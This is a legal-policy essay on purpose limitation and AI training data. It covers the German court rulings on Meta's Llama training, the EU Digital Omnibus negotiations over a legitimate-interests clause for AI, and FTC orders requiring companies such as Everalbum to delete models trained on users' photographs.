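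Pesch also argues that the court did not understand what Meta was building. Llama, Meta's family of models, can serve almost any purpose, and researchers have extracted personal data from several language models, including versions of Llama. She thinks the court paid too little attention to people who cannot object and to children who hold adult accounts under a false age. Some of this criticism is too harsh, because the court discussed at some length the people who cannot object, and it recognised that Meta was developing an independent model. The court's main problem was a lack of evidence about how often such a model would reveal anything about those people.

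In *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the law firm Freshfields defends the ruling on the grounds that Meta offered an opt-out, removed identifiers and used only public content, whereas many companies train on personal data without letting anyone object. The firm also argues that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible, and that companies now know what they have to do. Taylor Wessing is more cautious, saying the ruling gives nobody a "free pass" because each company must still prove necessity and balance the interests in its own case.

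Freshfields is right that a strict reading of the rule on sensitive data would be very impractical, since almost any large collection of posts contains a remark about someone's health. This is a good reason for lawmakers to change the rule, but it is less clear that a regional court should change it in eleven days.

Some of the safeguards also offered less protection than they seemed to. heise online's *Cologne ruling* lists the identifiers Meta promised to deal with, including full names, email addresses, bank accounts and number plates, but notes that faces in photographs remained visible. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

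Limited evidence is normal in urgent proceedings and usually does little damage, because full proceedings can correct a mistake. In this case they could not fully correct it, because Meta would already have trained on the posts. According to Pesch's sources, the judges suggested that Meta delay the training by two or three months, and Meta refused. Meta could later have made up most of what it lost from a short delay.

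### The Schleswig ruling and what followed

Meta started training on 27 May 2025. The Hamburg commissioner had announced at the hearing that he would start an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. He dropped the plan after the judgment, as Moos (2025) also notes in *Update Datenschutz*. Pesch reports that he did this in favour of a consistent European approach.

On 27 June a Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied for an injunction in another German state. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because the matter was not urgent. SOMI had known of the plan since April, more than a month before training began, and could have applied in that time. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging training already under way rather than a future plan, and that Meta's description of the data kept changing.

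The Schleswig court did not decide whether the training was lawful, but it was more critical on the facts than the Cologne court. Meta had said that its model was extremely unlikely to reveal personal data about private individuals, but had not ruled it out. The court inferred that the model, as well as the training data, must contain such data. If that is right, the GDPR continues to apply to the model. The court also thought it obvious that the announced training would involve data about children and special category data.

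Both rulings left the main question open. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* reports the Schleswig court's position that SOMI must pursue any violations in full proceedings. A German news report, *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, says that the Cologne decision cannot be appealed and that the consumer association was considering full proceedings. The European Commission has since proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for AI training.

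### Whether public posts are free to reuse

Meta's defence relied heavily on the common idea that information anyone can see is free for anyone to use. Elisa Orrù points out in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* that people apply this idea inconsistently. The charity Samaritans once released an app that warned Twitter users if an account they had chosen to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. The tweets were public, but the app drew so much criticism that it closed within days. Other tools that look for signs of distress on social media have reportedly been widely accepted.

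One response is to require consent for the reuse. Orrù thinks this is too much to ask of individuals, who cannot keep track of what strangers do with their posts years later. The objection is weaker in Meta's case, because Meta emailed its users about the plan and could have asked for their consent in the same email. But Orrù also notes that people who share their own data often reveal something about others, and asking account holders for consent would not solve that problem.

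Orrù finds more promise in a distinction, drawn by the legal scholar Marion Albers, between data and the information someone can get from them. A person who posts that a friend disappointed her means to tell people about the friendship, but an analyst might use the post as evidence about her mental health. This distinction partly helps Meta, since training mostly extracts general patterns of language and does not aim to learn anything new about her. It helps less if the model memorises her post, or if somebody later uses the model to assess people who write as she does.

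Orrù combines this distinction with contextual integrity and argues that anyone who wants to reuse public data in a new context should have to show convincingly that the use fits the norms of the context the data came from. Orrù does not discuss the Meta case, but the argument applies to it fairly directly.

The easiest difference to see is the audience. "Public" is a single setting on Facebook, but it covers many kinds of communication. A restaurant review is meant for strangers, while a message of condolence under a neighbour's photograph is meant for the family and perhaps other neighbours, even though strangers can read it. The norms that apply to a post depend more on whom it is for than on who can see it. Training treats both posts alike, and if the model repeats either of them, its new readers could be anywhere and will not see the conversation it belonged to.

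Training also changes the terms of sharing. A user can delete, correct or hide a public post, and other users can see who wrote it and when. Once Meta has trained on the post, the user has lost most of that control. Meta's precautions against scraping are good evidence that the norm for "public" posts did not allow bulk collection. Meta could reply that it was protecting users from outsiders and already held the posts itself, but a user who relied on that protection had no reason to think that Meta would do the collecting.

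How far the purpose changes depends on what the model is used for. An assistant that helps people write posts in their own dialect fits the purpose of a social network reasonably well. But Meta also offers its models to outside developers, and using one to sort invoices has nothing to do with why anyone joined Facebook.

People who post publicly therefore do not accept every later use, and there is a presumption against the training, at least for older posts and posts about other people. Meta could try to rebut this presumption on the grounds that Europeans would benefit from a model that handles their languages and customs well, and that the harm to most users is probably very small. But the EDPB warns that large-scale collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves, which would damage the conversations that a social network exists for. An evaluator might reasonably accept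 training on restaurant reviews and politicians' statements but reject it for condolences and pictures of other people's children. Meta selected posts by their visibility setting and the account holder's age, which cannot be used to separate these cases.

Orrù wants contextual integrity to allow for changing norms more readily than Nissenbaum does. For such changes, Orrù looks mainly to legislation, which at its best responds to what people want from new technology. A company's press release doesn't have the same authority to change norms, yet under the Cologne judgment, users had to expect AI training sixteen days after Meta first announced it publicly.

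### What the argument about legal basis left out

No one decided whether AI training was compatible with the purpose for which Meta had collected the posts. The DPC did not raise the issue in its questions to the EDPB, which left it to national regulators. Meta did not rely on Article 6(4), and the association focused on legitimate interests and sensitive data. The court was working quickly and mostly addressed the arguments the parties made.

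The balancing exercise weighs much the same things as the compatibility test, but only the compatibility test requires the close link between the old and new purposes that the Court of Justice looked for in *Digi*. Under the balancing exercise, a company with an important enough interest can win even if its new project is unrelated to the service people signed up for.

The value of the new project also counts differently under Article 6(4). In the Cologne case, Europe's ambition to lead in AI helped Meta because it gave Meta's interest more weight. Article 6(4) does not mention the benefits of the new purpose. Its list of factors is open-ended, so a court could perhaps consider those benefits, but they would be one factor among several rather than one of two sides being weighed.

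Meta might have had some success under the compatibility test, but probably not for older posts. It told the court in Schleswig that its AI is an integrated part of its platforms, and repairing or improving a service is often closely related to providing it. But the Cologne court found that training an independent model went far beyond product improvement and that users could not have expected it before June 2024. On those findings, the link between the training and the original purpose of older posts looks weak, and some of the posts were sensitive. These problems probably outweigh the removal of identifiers and the opt-out, which count in Meta's favour. If Meta had failed the test, it would have needed users' consent or a law permitting the training, and an opt-out would not have been a substitute.

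Meta can more easily defend training on posts written after June 2024. It could say that training was by then one of its purposes for collecting them, so the purpose never changed. This argument requires that Meta had described the training specifically enough. The woman whose sister wrote about her divorce is in a worse position, because Meta announced its new purpose to its users and she may not be one of them.

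## The EU proposal to write AI training into data protection law

The Cologne court had eleven days to decide whether legitimate interests could support Meta's AI training and how to treat sensitive remarks in people's posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle both questions by law in the Digital Omnibus, a two-part package amending several laws. The first part mainly postponed deadlines in the AI Act. Parliament announced its approval in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and this part has been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The second part would amend the GDPR, and lawmakers are still negotiating it.

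### What the Commission proposed

The main clause on AI is a new Article 88c, which covers processing necessary for a controller's interests "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system", as quoted by the web analytics company SealMetrics. A controller could base such processing on legitimate interests unless the data subjects' interests outweighed its own or another law required consent. It would also need safeguards, which Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists as data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

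Article 88c would confirm a legal basis, but it would not amend the rule against incompatible purposes. The Commission's change to that rule would treat reuse for research as compatible without any check under Article 6(4). The EDPB already reads the rule as presuming that such reuse is compatible, so the new wording would mostly make the presumption firmer. The Commission also wanted to define scientific research broadly enough to include work that supports innovation and serves a commercial interest, which would have let more companies use the presumption.

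A new exception in Article 9 would cover special category data that remains in training sets. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from appearing in a model's outputs or reaching anyone else. The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about a person would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify them.

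### The Council's position

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first rejected the article on AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026) reported this from a draft dated 15 April 2026. The governments were then stricter than the data protection authorities, since the EDPB and the EDPS had favoured the article if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The idea soon returned in a draft of 21 May, which Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*.

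In June it was still only in the recitals of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the Council's position. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), this disappointed supporters of the reform because recitals can influence how people interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI with Article 88c removed. The governments did not adopt the June draft. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time.

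Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and restored the article as Article 88bis. On 21 October, the governments agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany wanted a study of how the new cookie rules would affect the economy and, according to Cornelißen, also thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly. These objections seem to have had little to do with AI training.

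| Clause | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests | A possible basis for developing and operating AI, with a balancing exercise | The same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Special category data | Exception for data that remain despite efforts to avoid them | Exception for incidental, leftover data only |
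| Reuse for research | Compatible without an Article 6(4) check | The same in the June draft, which stresses that safeguards apply |
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the organisation can identify the person | Unchanged, but with a new article on pseudonymised data |

For individuals, the most important change may be to the right to object, because they would have to give reasons for objecting and the company could sometimes refuse. The June draft mentioned an unconditional right to object, but only in a recital, as one of several safeguards to consider.

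Article 21 of the GDPR currently lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing based on a contract. Cornelißen says the Council would extend this right to AI processing on any legal basis. A shop could then no longer avoid objections by arguing that the contract under which it collected the data is also the legal basis for training its chatbot. The privacy group noyb dismisses the Council's reference to Article 21, arguing that the right would apply anyway, but this isn't true when a company relies on a contract.

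Parliament has not agreed on its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy. In early October, Ströbele Romero wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission would then negotiate the final text, so any of these clauses could still change.

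### Old customer emails under the three sets of rules

A hypothetical energy supplier has kept twelve years of customers' emails, which it collected to answer questions and settle billing disputes. A few customers mentioned an illness to explain a missed payment. The supplier now wants to train a chatbot on the emails, use it to answer its own customers and license it to other energy companies.

Under current law, the supplier must first pass the compatibility test. A chatbot for its own customers is fairly closely linked to the emails' original purpose, but a product for other companies is not. The supplier also needs a legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interests, it has to guess how its regulator will weigh the interests of people who wrote to it in 2014 and could not have expected their emails to be used to train AI.

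The remarks about illness are harder to deal with. Meta could argue that its users had made such facts public themselves, but these customers wrote privately to the supplier. Many have since moved away, so asking for their explicit consent is impractical. The supplier can filter the emails, but no filter is perfect, and a single missed remark may put the training in breach of Article 9.

The Commission's text would help the supplier with the last two problems. The supplier could defend its legal basis more easily, and a missed remark would no longer make the training unlawful if the supplier had tried to filter out such remarks and dealt properly with any it found later. In return, the supplier would have to let everyone, including former customers, opt out without giving a reason.

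Under the Council's text, a former customer would need a reason to object, and the exception for health remarks would be narrower. In the June draft, the supplier has to document its filtering and monitor how well it works. The exception does not cover what people tell an AI system once it is in use, so the supplier could not rely on it for illnesses that customers mention to the finished chatbot. It also does not apply if the supplier needs the health data, for instance to teach the chatbot to recognise seriously ill customers whose power should not be cut off. That seems a better reason for using the remarks than failure to remove them, but it would require a different exception.

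### What would happen to the compatibility test

The test still formally applies to the supplier's chatbot under both texts. Under the June draft, a controller relying on legitimate interests for AI must still meet "all other requirements and principles" of the GDPR, which include purpose limitation. The supplier would probably fail the test for the version it wants to license.

It could argue that the new article is itself an EU law authorising the change of purpose, which would make the test unnecessary. This argument is weak, because neither version of the article authorises any particular change of purpose. The test is more likely to be neglected, as it was in Cologne, and an article on AI and legitimate interests would encourage that.

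Lawmakers would presume that research meets the test. The June draft describes research as autonomous, independent, free from undue pressure and meant to add to society's general knowledge. The controller has to show that its project fits this description, which a team building a commercial chatbot would struggle to do. But the draft lets private companies commission research and use the results commercially. The supplier could pay a university to train a model on the emails as a research project, then install the model in its call centre. It is unclear whether the compatibility test would apply then, especially if the finished model contained no personal data.

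The Council's article on pseudonymised data could let some developers avoid the test. Cornelißen explains that such data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people they relate to. The Council presents the article as a clarification of existing case law. If the supplier replaces customers' names with codes and sends the emails to an independent AI developer that cannot work out who wrote them, purpose limitation would not restrict what the developer does with them. The supplier would still have to justify sharing the emails, and a developer working on the supplier's behalf would remain under the GDPR. The article might not help the independent developer much in this example, because emails about someone's house, bills and illness often reveal who wrote them.

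### The case for the change

Supporters argue that European companies cannot tell what the law permits. In *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026), the European AI Forum blames "legal uncertainty" and "fragmented national enforcement" for holding back European start-ups, while the United States and China have made large-scale training easier. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, expects the Council's text to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee promised to keep high standards for privacy as well, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

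The concern about uncertainty is fair, because Meta's plan drew complaints in eleven countries and two German courts described its risks quite differently. The June draft also lists ways training can benefit the public, such as detecting bias or making services more accessible.

It is less clear that the new article would provide much certainty. Companies already rely on legitimate interests with the EDPB's approval, but they cannot predict the result of the balancing exercise, which they would still have to carry out case by case. The same national regulators would check their work and could still reach different decisions. Truth on the Market, which favours reform, had warned in March that changing the text without changing enforcement would achieve too little. White reports that even Lokke Moerel, a long-standing critic of purpose limitation, thinks the Commission's original AI proposals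 "create more issues than they simplify". The exception for leftover sensitive data would provide more certainty, because it deals with a problem that careful developers cannot fully solve under the present law.

### "Digital expropriation" and Korff's warning

In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that companies could use everything they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, for almost any project involving some AI. Schrems had already said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game". noyb also objects that the Commission chose a fast procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

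noyb's *KI* (2026), written about a leaked draft in September, predicted that companies would no longer have to balance interests in each case. Cornelißen says the agreed text still requires this balancing, because it is part of the legal basis that Article 88bis refers to. On that reading, noyb goes too far in saying AI processing would automatically be lawful. It also says little about purpose limitation, which could still stop a company from using old data.

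noyb has a better argument about how the balancing would turn out. It expects AI companies to win in nearly every case, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* similarly fears a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. The Cologne court already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of the AI Act, and a court would probably go further if the GDPR itself named that interest.

The group also doubts that the change would make Europe more competitive, since most European companies have much less data and capital than their American rivals. A start-up would save some legal costs, but a company with twenty years of messages from hundreds of millions of people would gain far more.

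Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is more worried about the definition of personal data. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper he wrote for the company in October. Korff thinks the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions made with AI. He welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's narrower definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He argues that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection and violate the EU's Charter. He also criticises Article 10 of the AI Act for exceptions that weaken purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people need them most.

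Korff's warning matters more than noyb's for purpose limitation. Under Article 88bis, a company that reuses personal data still has to respect the original purpose, at least in principle. If the data stop being personal, neither that duty nor the rest of the GDPR applies. The Council's article on pseudonymised data brings back part of what the Commission wanted, but only for recipients who cannot identify anyone. How strictly regulators judge what a recipient could find out will determine whether this is a modest clarification or the revival Korff fears.

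### Whether AI can be a context

Latvia objected to the proposal in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) because the GDPR is technologically neutral, meaning it applies the same rules whatever technique a controller uses. Latvia also argued that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law. Contextual integrity supports a similar objection.

Article 88c covers processing "in the context of" AI, but AI is not a context in Nissenbaum's sense, because it has no roles or ends of its own. Hospitals, banks and dating services can all train models. The same article would apply to a patient's messages to a nurse and a customer's complaint about a late delivery, although very different norms govern them. Mussgnug's criticism of treating AI as new ground applies well to this approach.

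The new article could produce odd results for the energy supplier. To find out why customers complain, it could either have an analyst count the reasons in a spreadsheet or train a model to sort the emails. The customers' interests are much the same in both cases, and the spreadsheet is less likely to expose the customers, but the article would help the supplier only if it trained the model.

The technique used to process data can still matter under contextual integrity, since a model, unlike a spreadsheet in a locked office, may repeat a private remark to a stranger. Special safeguards for AI are therefore easy to justify, such as the duty to keep leftover health data out of a model's answers. Special permissions are harder to justify, because using AI does not make it any more appropriate to reuse a customer's emails.

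The balancing exercise could correct some of this. The June draft would require controllers to consider what people reasonably expect from their relationship with the company, and to respect technical signals that a service does not want outsiders using its data for AI. A careful regulator could treat the nurse's messages and the sofa complaint very differently on those grounds, but it would still weigh each against an interest that lawmakers had already endorsed in general terms.

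An evaluator should give some weight to a new law, but it would be little guide to the terms on which people shared information twelve years earlier. Legislation for a particular setting would fit contextual integrity better. The EU already has one such law, the European Health Data Space regulation. It lets approved users reuse health records inside secure systems for listed purposes, including training algorithms, and forbids them to re-identify patients. Lawmakers could write comparable rules for customer correspondence or social media posts. Doing so would take much longer than passing a single article to cover every use of AI, and it would give companies more rules to learn, which the Omnibus was supposed to prevent.

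## Photographs used to train face recognition, and what happens to the model

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to destroy models they had already built, whereas the disputes over Meta's posts and the pandemic health records were mostly about whether training could start or continue. The Commission's best-known order of this kind, issued in 2021, was against Everalbum, a Californian company that used its customers' photographs to develop face recognition for other businesses.

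### Everalbum

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, about 12 million people installed Ever, Everalbum's app for storing and organising photographs. In February 2017 the company added a feature called "Friends", which grouped a user's photographs by the faces in them. Users could tag a face with a name or a word like "Mom". Everalbum switched the feature on for everyone and at first gave them no way to switch it off.

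Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers called a face embedding. Developers train it on many pictures of the same people until two pictures of one person produce similar numbers. Ever's users had done much of the labelling by tagging their friends. Four times between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted faces from users' photographs, millions in all, selected clear images of people who were tagged in enough pictures, and combined them with public datasets. It discarded the first two versions of the resulting technology and entered the third in a government accuracy test. It used the fourth both in Ever and in Paravision, a brand that sold face recognition for security, access control and payments.

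Everalbum collected the photographs to store them for their owners. Using them to sort albums better is close to that purpose, but using them in a security product for other companies is not, so the Paravision reuse would probably have failed the GDPR's compatibility test. The FTC did not have to apply that test, because it enforces a law against deceptive and unfair practices. It charged Everalbum with two deceptions. A help article implied that face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also promised to delete the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them all until at least October 2019.

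The FTC's complaint described how Everalbum trained its models, but neither charge concerned the training. Everalbum could have trained the same models without committing either deception if it had never published the help article and had deleted old accounts on time. For the fourth dataset, it included only people who had switched face recognition on or clicked "Yes" in a pop-up message. But the message only asked whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends. Users who agreed to that had not agreed to help build a security product, and under the GDPR their consent would not have covered it.

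Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made the settlement final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, including models trained only on people who had clicked "Yes". The company would also have to tell American users all its purposes, separately from its privacy policy, and get their express consent before training face recognition on their images in future. The remedy was therefore much closer to purpose limitation than the charges were.

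The consent rule requires Everalbum to ask the user who uploaded a photograph, but not the friends who appear in it. Its help article had said that by turning on face recognition, users confirmed that everyone in their photographs approved, though few users can have asked them all.

Contextual integrity helps show what is wrong with this. A guest at a birthday party expects the host to keep the pictures and show them to relatives. The guest is the subject of the information and the host is the sender, so the host's consent cannot settle whether a company may use the guest's face to train face recognition. The photographs never left Everalbum, which raises the same difficulty as the pharmacy's chatbot, but when friends let each other take pictures, the terms plainly do not include building a security product.

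Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In his statement, published in the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), he wrote that earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. He also noted that the company had been more careful with people in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which have their own biometric data laws. Everalbum had asked users there about face recognition almost a year before it asked other Americans, and had left their faces out of its third dataset.

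### From Kurbo to OkCupid

Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had obtained Facebook users' information through an app, received such an order before Everalbum did. The FTC's 2019 order against the firm covered algorithms, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. But the remedy became more common after 2021.

In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the company had collected health information from children as young as eight without the parental notice and consent that American law requires. According to the Justice Department, WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the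 FTC had not previously used algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion, under the children's privacy law. The alleged violation was in how the companies collected the data, so the case did not depend on whether they had kept to their original purpose.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to try to identify suspected shoplifters in its shops. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged many innocent customers, and in December 2023 it banned the chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed with them, and direct third parties to do the same.

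The OkCupid case is a much clearer example of repurposing. In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, an AI company, asked one of the dating site's founders for data. He wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photographs, along with their location and demographic information. Clarifai paid nothing, signed no formal agreement and accepted no limits on what it could do with the data. It had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it.

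This transfer fails both tests. People upload pictures to a dating site so that possible partners can see them, and training face recognition has no close link with that purpose. The recipient and the terms of sharing also changed completely. The FTC again charged deception, because OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy not to share personal information with this kind of outside party unless users could opt out.

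Yet the settlement the FTC announced on 30 March 2026 did not require anyone to delete the photographs or the models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how OkCupid handles personal information. It also requires them to keep records and report on their compliance, but imposes no financial penalty. The settlement needed a judge's approval, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in April.

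On the day of the announcement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that he kept all options open but wanted a remedy "to actually solve the problem". They note that a recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either, though the agency often required it when Lina Khan was chair. Whether US companies have to delete models therefore depends a good deal on who runs the FTC.

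Clarifai deleted the data anyway. The Next Web reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told a congresswoman's office nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and would have had difficulty doing so on the same theory, because Clarifai had made no promises to OkCupid's users. Under the GDPR, Clarifai would have been a controller and would have needed its own legal basis for processing the data.

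Individuals can also sue under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires a company to tell people the specific purpose for which it collects their face data and to get their written permission. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes a proposed class action that accuses Meta of taking facial data from Facebook and Instagram pictures to train AI. Meta asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photographs and that it is exempt from the law because it has a financial services subsidiary. The judge had not ruled by November 2026.

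Almost anyone in the plaintiffs' position would struggle to answer Meta's first argument. A court should not award damages to people whose pictures a company never used, but usually only the company knows which pictures it used. The FTC could describe Everalbum's four datasets in detail because it had the power to investigate the company.

### What deleting a model achieves

Removing one person's data from a trained model is hard, but a company can always delete the whole model. Deletion also stops a company from profiting by breaking its promises, as Everalbum would have done if it could have deleted the photographs and kept the software. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 similarly accepts that regulators may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model.

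The order probably changed little for Everalbum itself, though it may have done more to warn other companies. According to the law firm Weil (2021), the company had shut down the Ever app in August 2020, citing competition from Apple and Google. Paravision told Biometric Update that it had released a new model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever's users. The FTC announced its proposed order four months later, so it covered models the company had already replaced. Paravision presumably kept whatever customers and expertise the old models had brought it.

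Derived models are a harder problem because an engineer can build one without using the original photographs, either by starting from an old model's weights or by training a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a pro-business legal group, thought the Everalbum order left unclear how far the duty to delete extends to derived models. The order's words "in whole or in part" seem to cover a model that starts from the old weights. It is more doubtful that they cover an imitation, since its developers may have used only the old model's output. The Rite Aid order has broader wording. Law360 reports that it covers data, models and algorithms "derived in whole or in part" from the customers' images.

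But the rule's broad wording would also require a developer to destroy a large model, and everything built on it, if one unlawful source made up a thousandth of the training data. A regulator might order this for a shoplifting detector, but it would surely hesitate to destroy a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on. Regulators may therefore be least likely to use this remedy against the companies with the largest models.

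Other people may also hold copies of the model. Everalbum's order did not require it to recall models from its customers. Rite Aid had to instruct its suppliers to delete theirs, which is better but works only if the suppliers comply. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. In Clarifai's case, The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived versions of the models survive. Clarifai told the congresswoman's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but that does not settle whether it had shared a model.

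It is also difficult to prove that a file no longer exists. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, keep records for the FTC and make its staff available for interviews. A company with a reputation to protect will probably take these measures seriously. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC also promised to publish the company's compliance report after an advocacy group asked for it. But a report can describe what a company deleted without ruling out another copy. Clarifai was not under an order, so it had no comparable duty to keep records of what it did with the models over nearly twelve years.

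### Tying a model to its original purpose

Model deletion deals with models that a company should not have built. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, are more worried about models built lawfully and for a good reason.

In their example, patients at a university hospital volunteer anonymised medical records and voice recordings, and a research group uses them to train a model that detects depression and anxiety from speech. The training methods leave no personal data in the weights. The model ends up screening job applicants, but the group could equally sell it to an insurer, which would run it on phone calls from people applying for a policy.

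European law gives the patients no say in this sale, because purpose limitation stopped applying once their data were anonymous. The applicants have more protection, because their voices are personal data and the insurer needs their explicit consent or another exception to estimate their mental health. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect the insurer to get consent easily, because applicants who refuse will not get the policy. Such consent may well be invalid, since the GDPR requires people to give it freely, but few applicants will go to court. The insurer could also include the model in a larger risk calculation, so that the estimate of depression would affect the premium without appearing in anyone's file.

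The volunteers' decision to take part has therefore affected people who were never in the study. For example, the insurer can use what the researchers learned from a few hundred patients to estimate the same facts about anyone whose voice it can record. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this a form of informational power, and argue that the law should control who possesses such a model and where it may go before anyone uses it on a particular applicant.

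Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. A second rule would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove why the data was originally collected and keep to that purpose, even if the data is anonymous. Without this rule, the hospital could give the insurer the anonymised recordings and let it train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large British store of health data for research, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

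These rules would bind the hospital, the insurer and anyone who later modified the model or passed it on. Developers would have to register with a supervisory authority if others could put their model to a high-risk use, even if their own purpose was harmless. Under these rules, Everalbum could have trained a model to sort its users' albums but could not have sold it to security companies, regardless of what its help article said. Clarifai would have had to show why OkCupid's users had uploaded their pictures, and could not have trained on them at all.

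The most convincing argument for the proposal is about trust. The patients volunteered to improve psychiatric treatment, and many would presumably have refused if they had known the result would help an insurer reject people like them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that limits on reuse therefore help research, because people will volunteer more readily if the results are used only for research. They do not test this, but the doctors' reaction to Foresight makes it plausible.

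The proposal protects the insurance applicants less reliably. An insurer could record its own customers' calls, compare them with later claims and train a similar model without the hospital's help. If it told customers it was recording them to assess risk, using the model for that would respect the original purpose, and the applicants would be no better off. A law that forbade insurers to estimate mental illness from people's voices would protect applicants wherever the model came from. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could answer that such a law applies only after the insurer has the model, and that applicants may never find out about a violation. That is a reason to have both laws, but if lawmakers passed only one, the ban on use would protect the applicants better.

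How strict the proposed rule would be is also unclear. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR's compatibility test as insubstantial, partly because companies apply it to themselves. Their own definition ties a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected, but elsewhere they would allow "compatible purposes" for training data. Allowing compatible purposes would bring back much of the test's weakness, while ruling them out might prevent the hospital from lending its model to a suicide prevention helpline. One of their examples of a purpose, "medical care", would probably cover the helpline, but an insurer could try to argue that it also covers its own illness prevention programme.

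### General-purpose models and the AI Act

The rule is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Its training data may include novels, court rulings and posts in which patients compare their medicines, all written for different reasons. Hardly any use will fit if the law ties the model to all the writers' purposes, but almost every use will fit if the law ties it to the purpose of the company that scraped the texts, which was to train a general-purpose model. CNIL would accept a stated purpose that includes answering questions and classifying text, which would cover an insurer using the model to sort applicants' emails by signs of depression.

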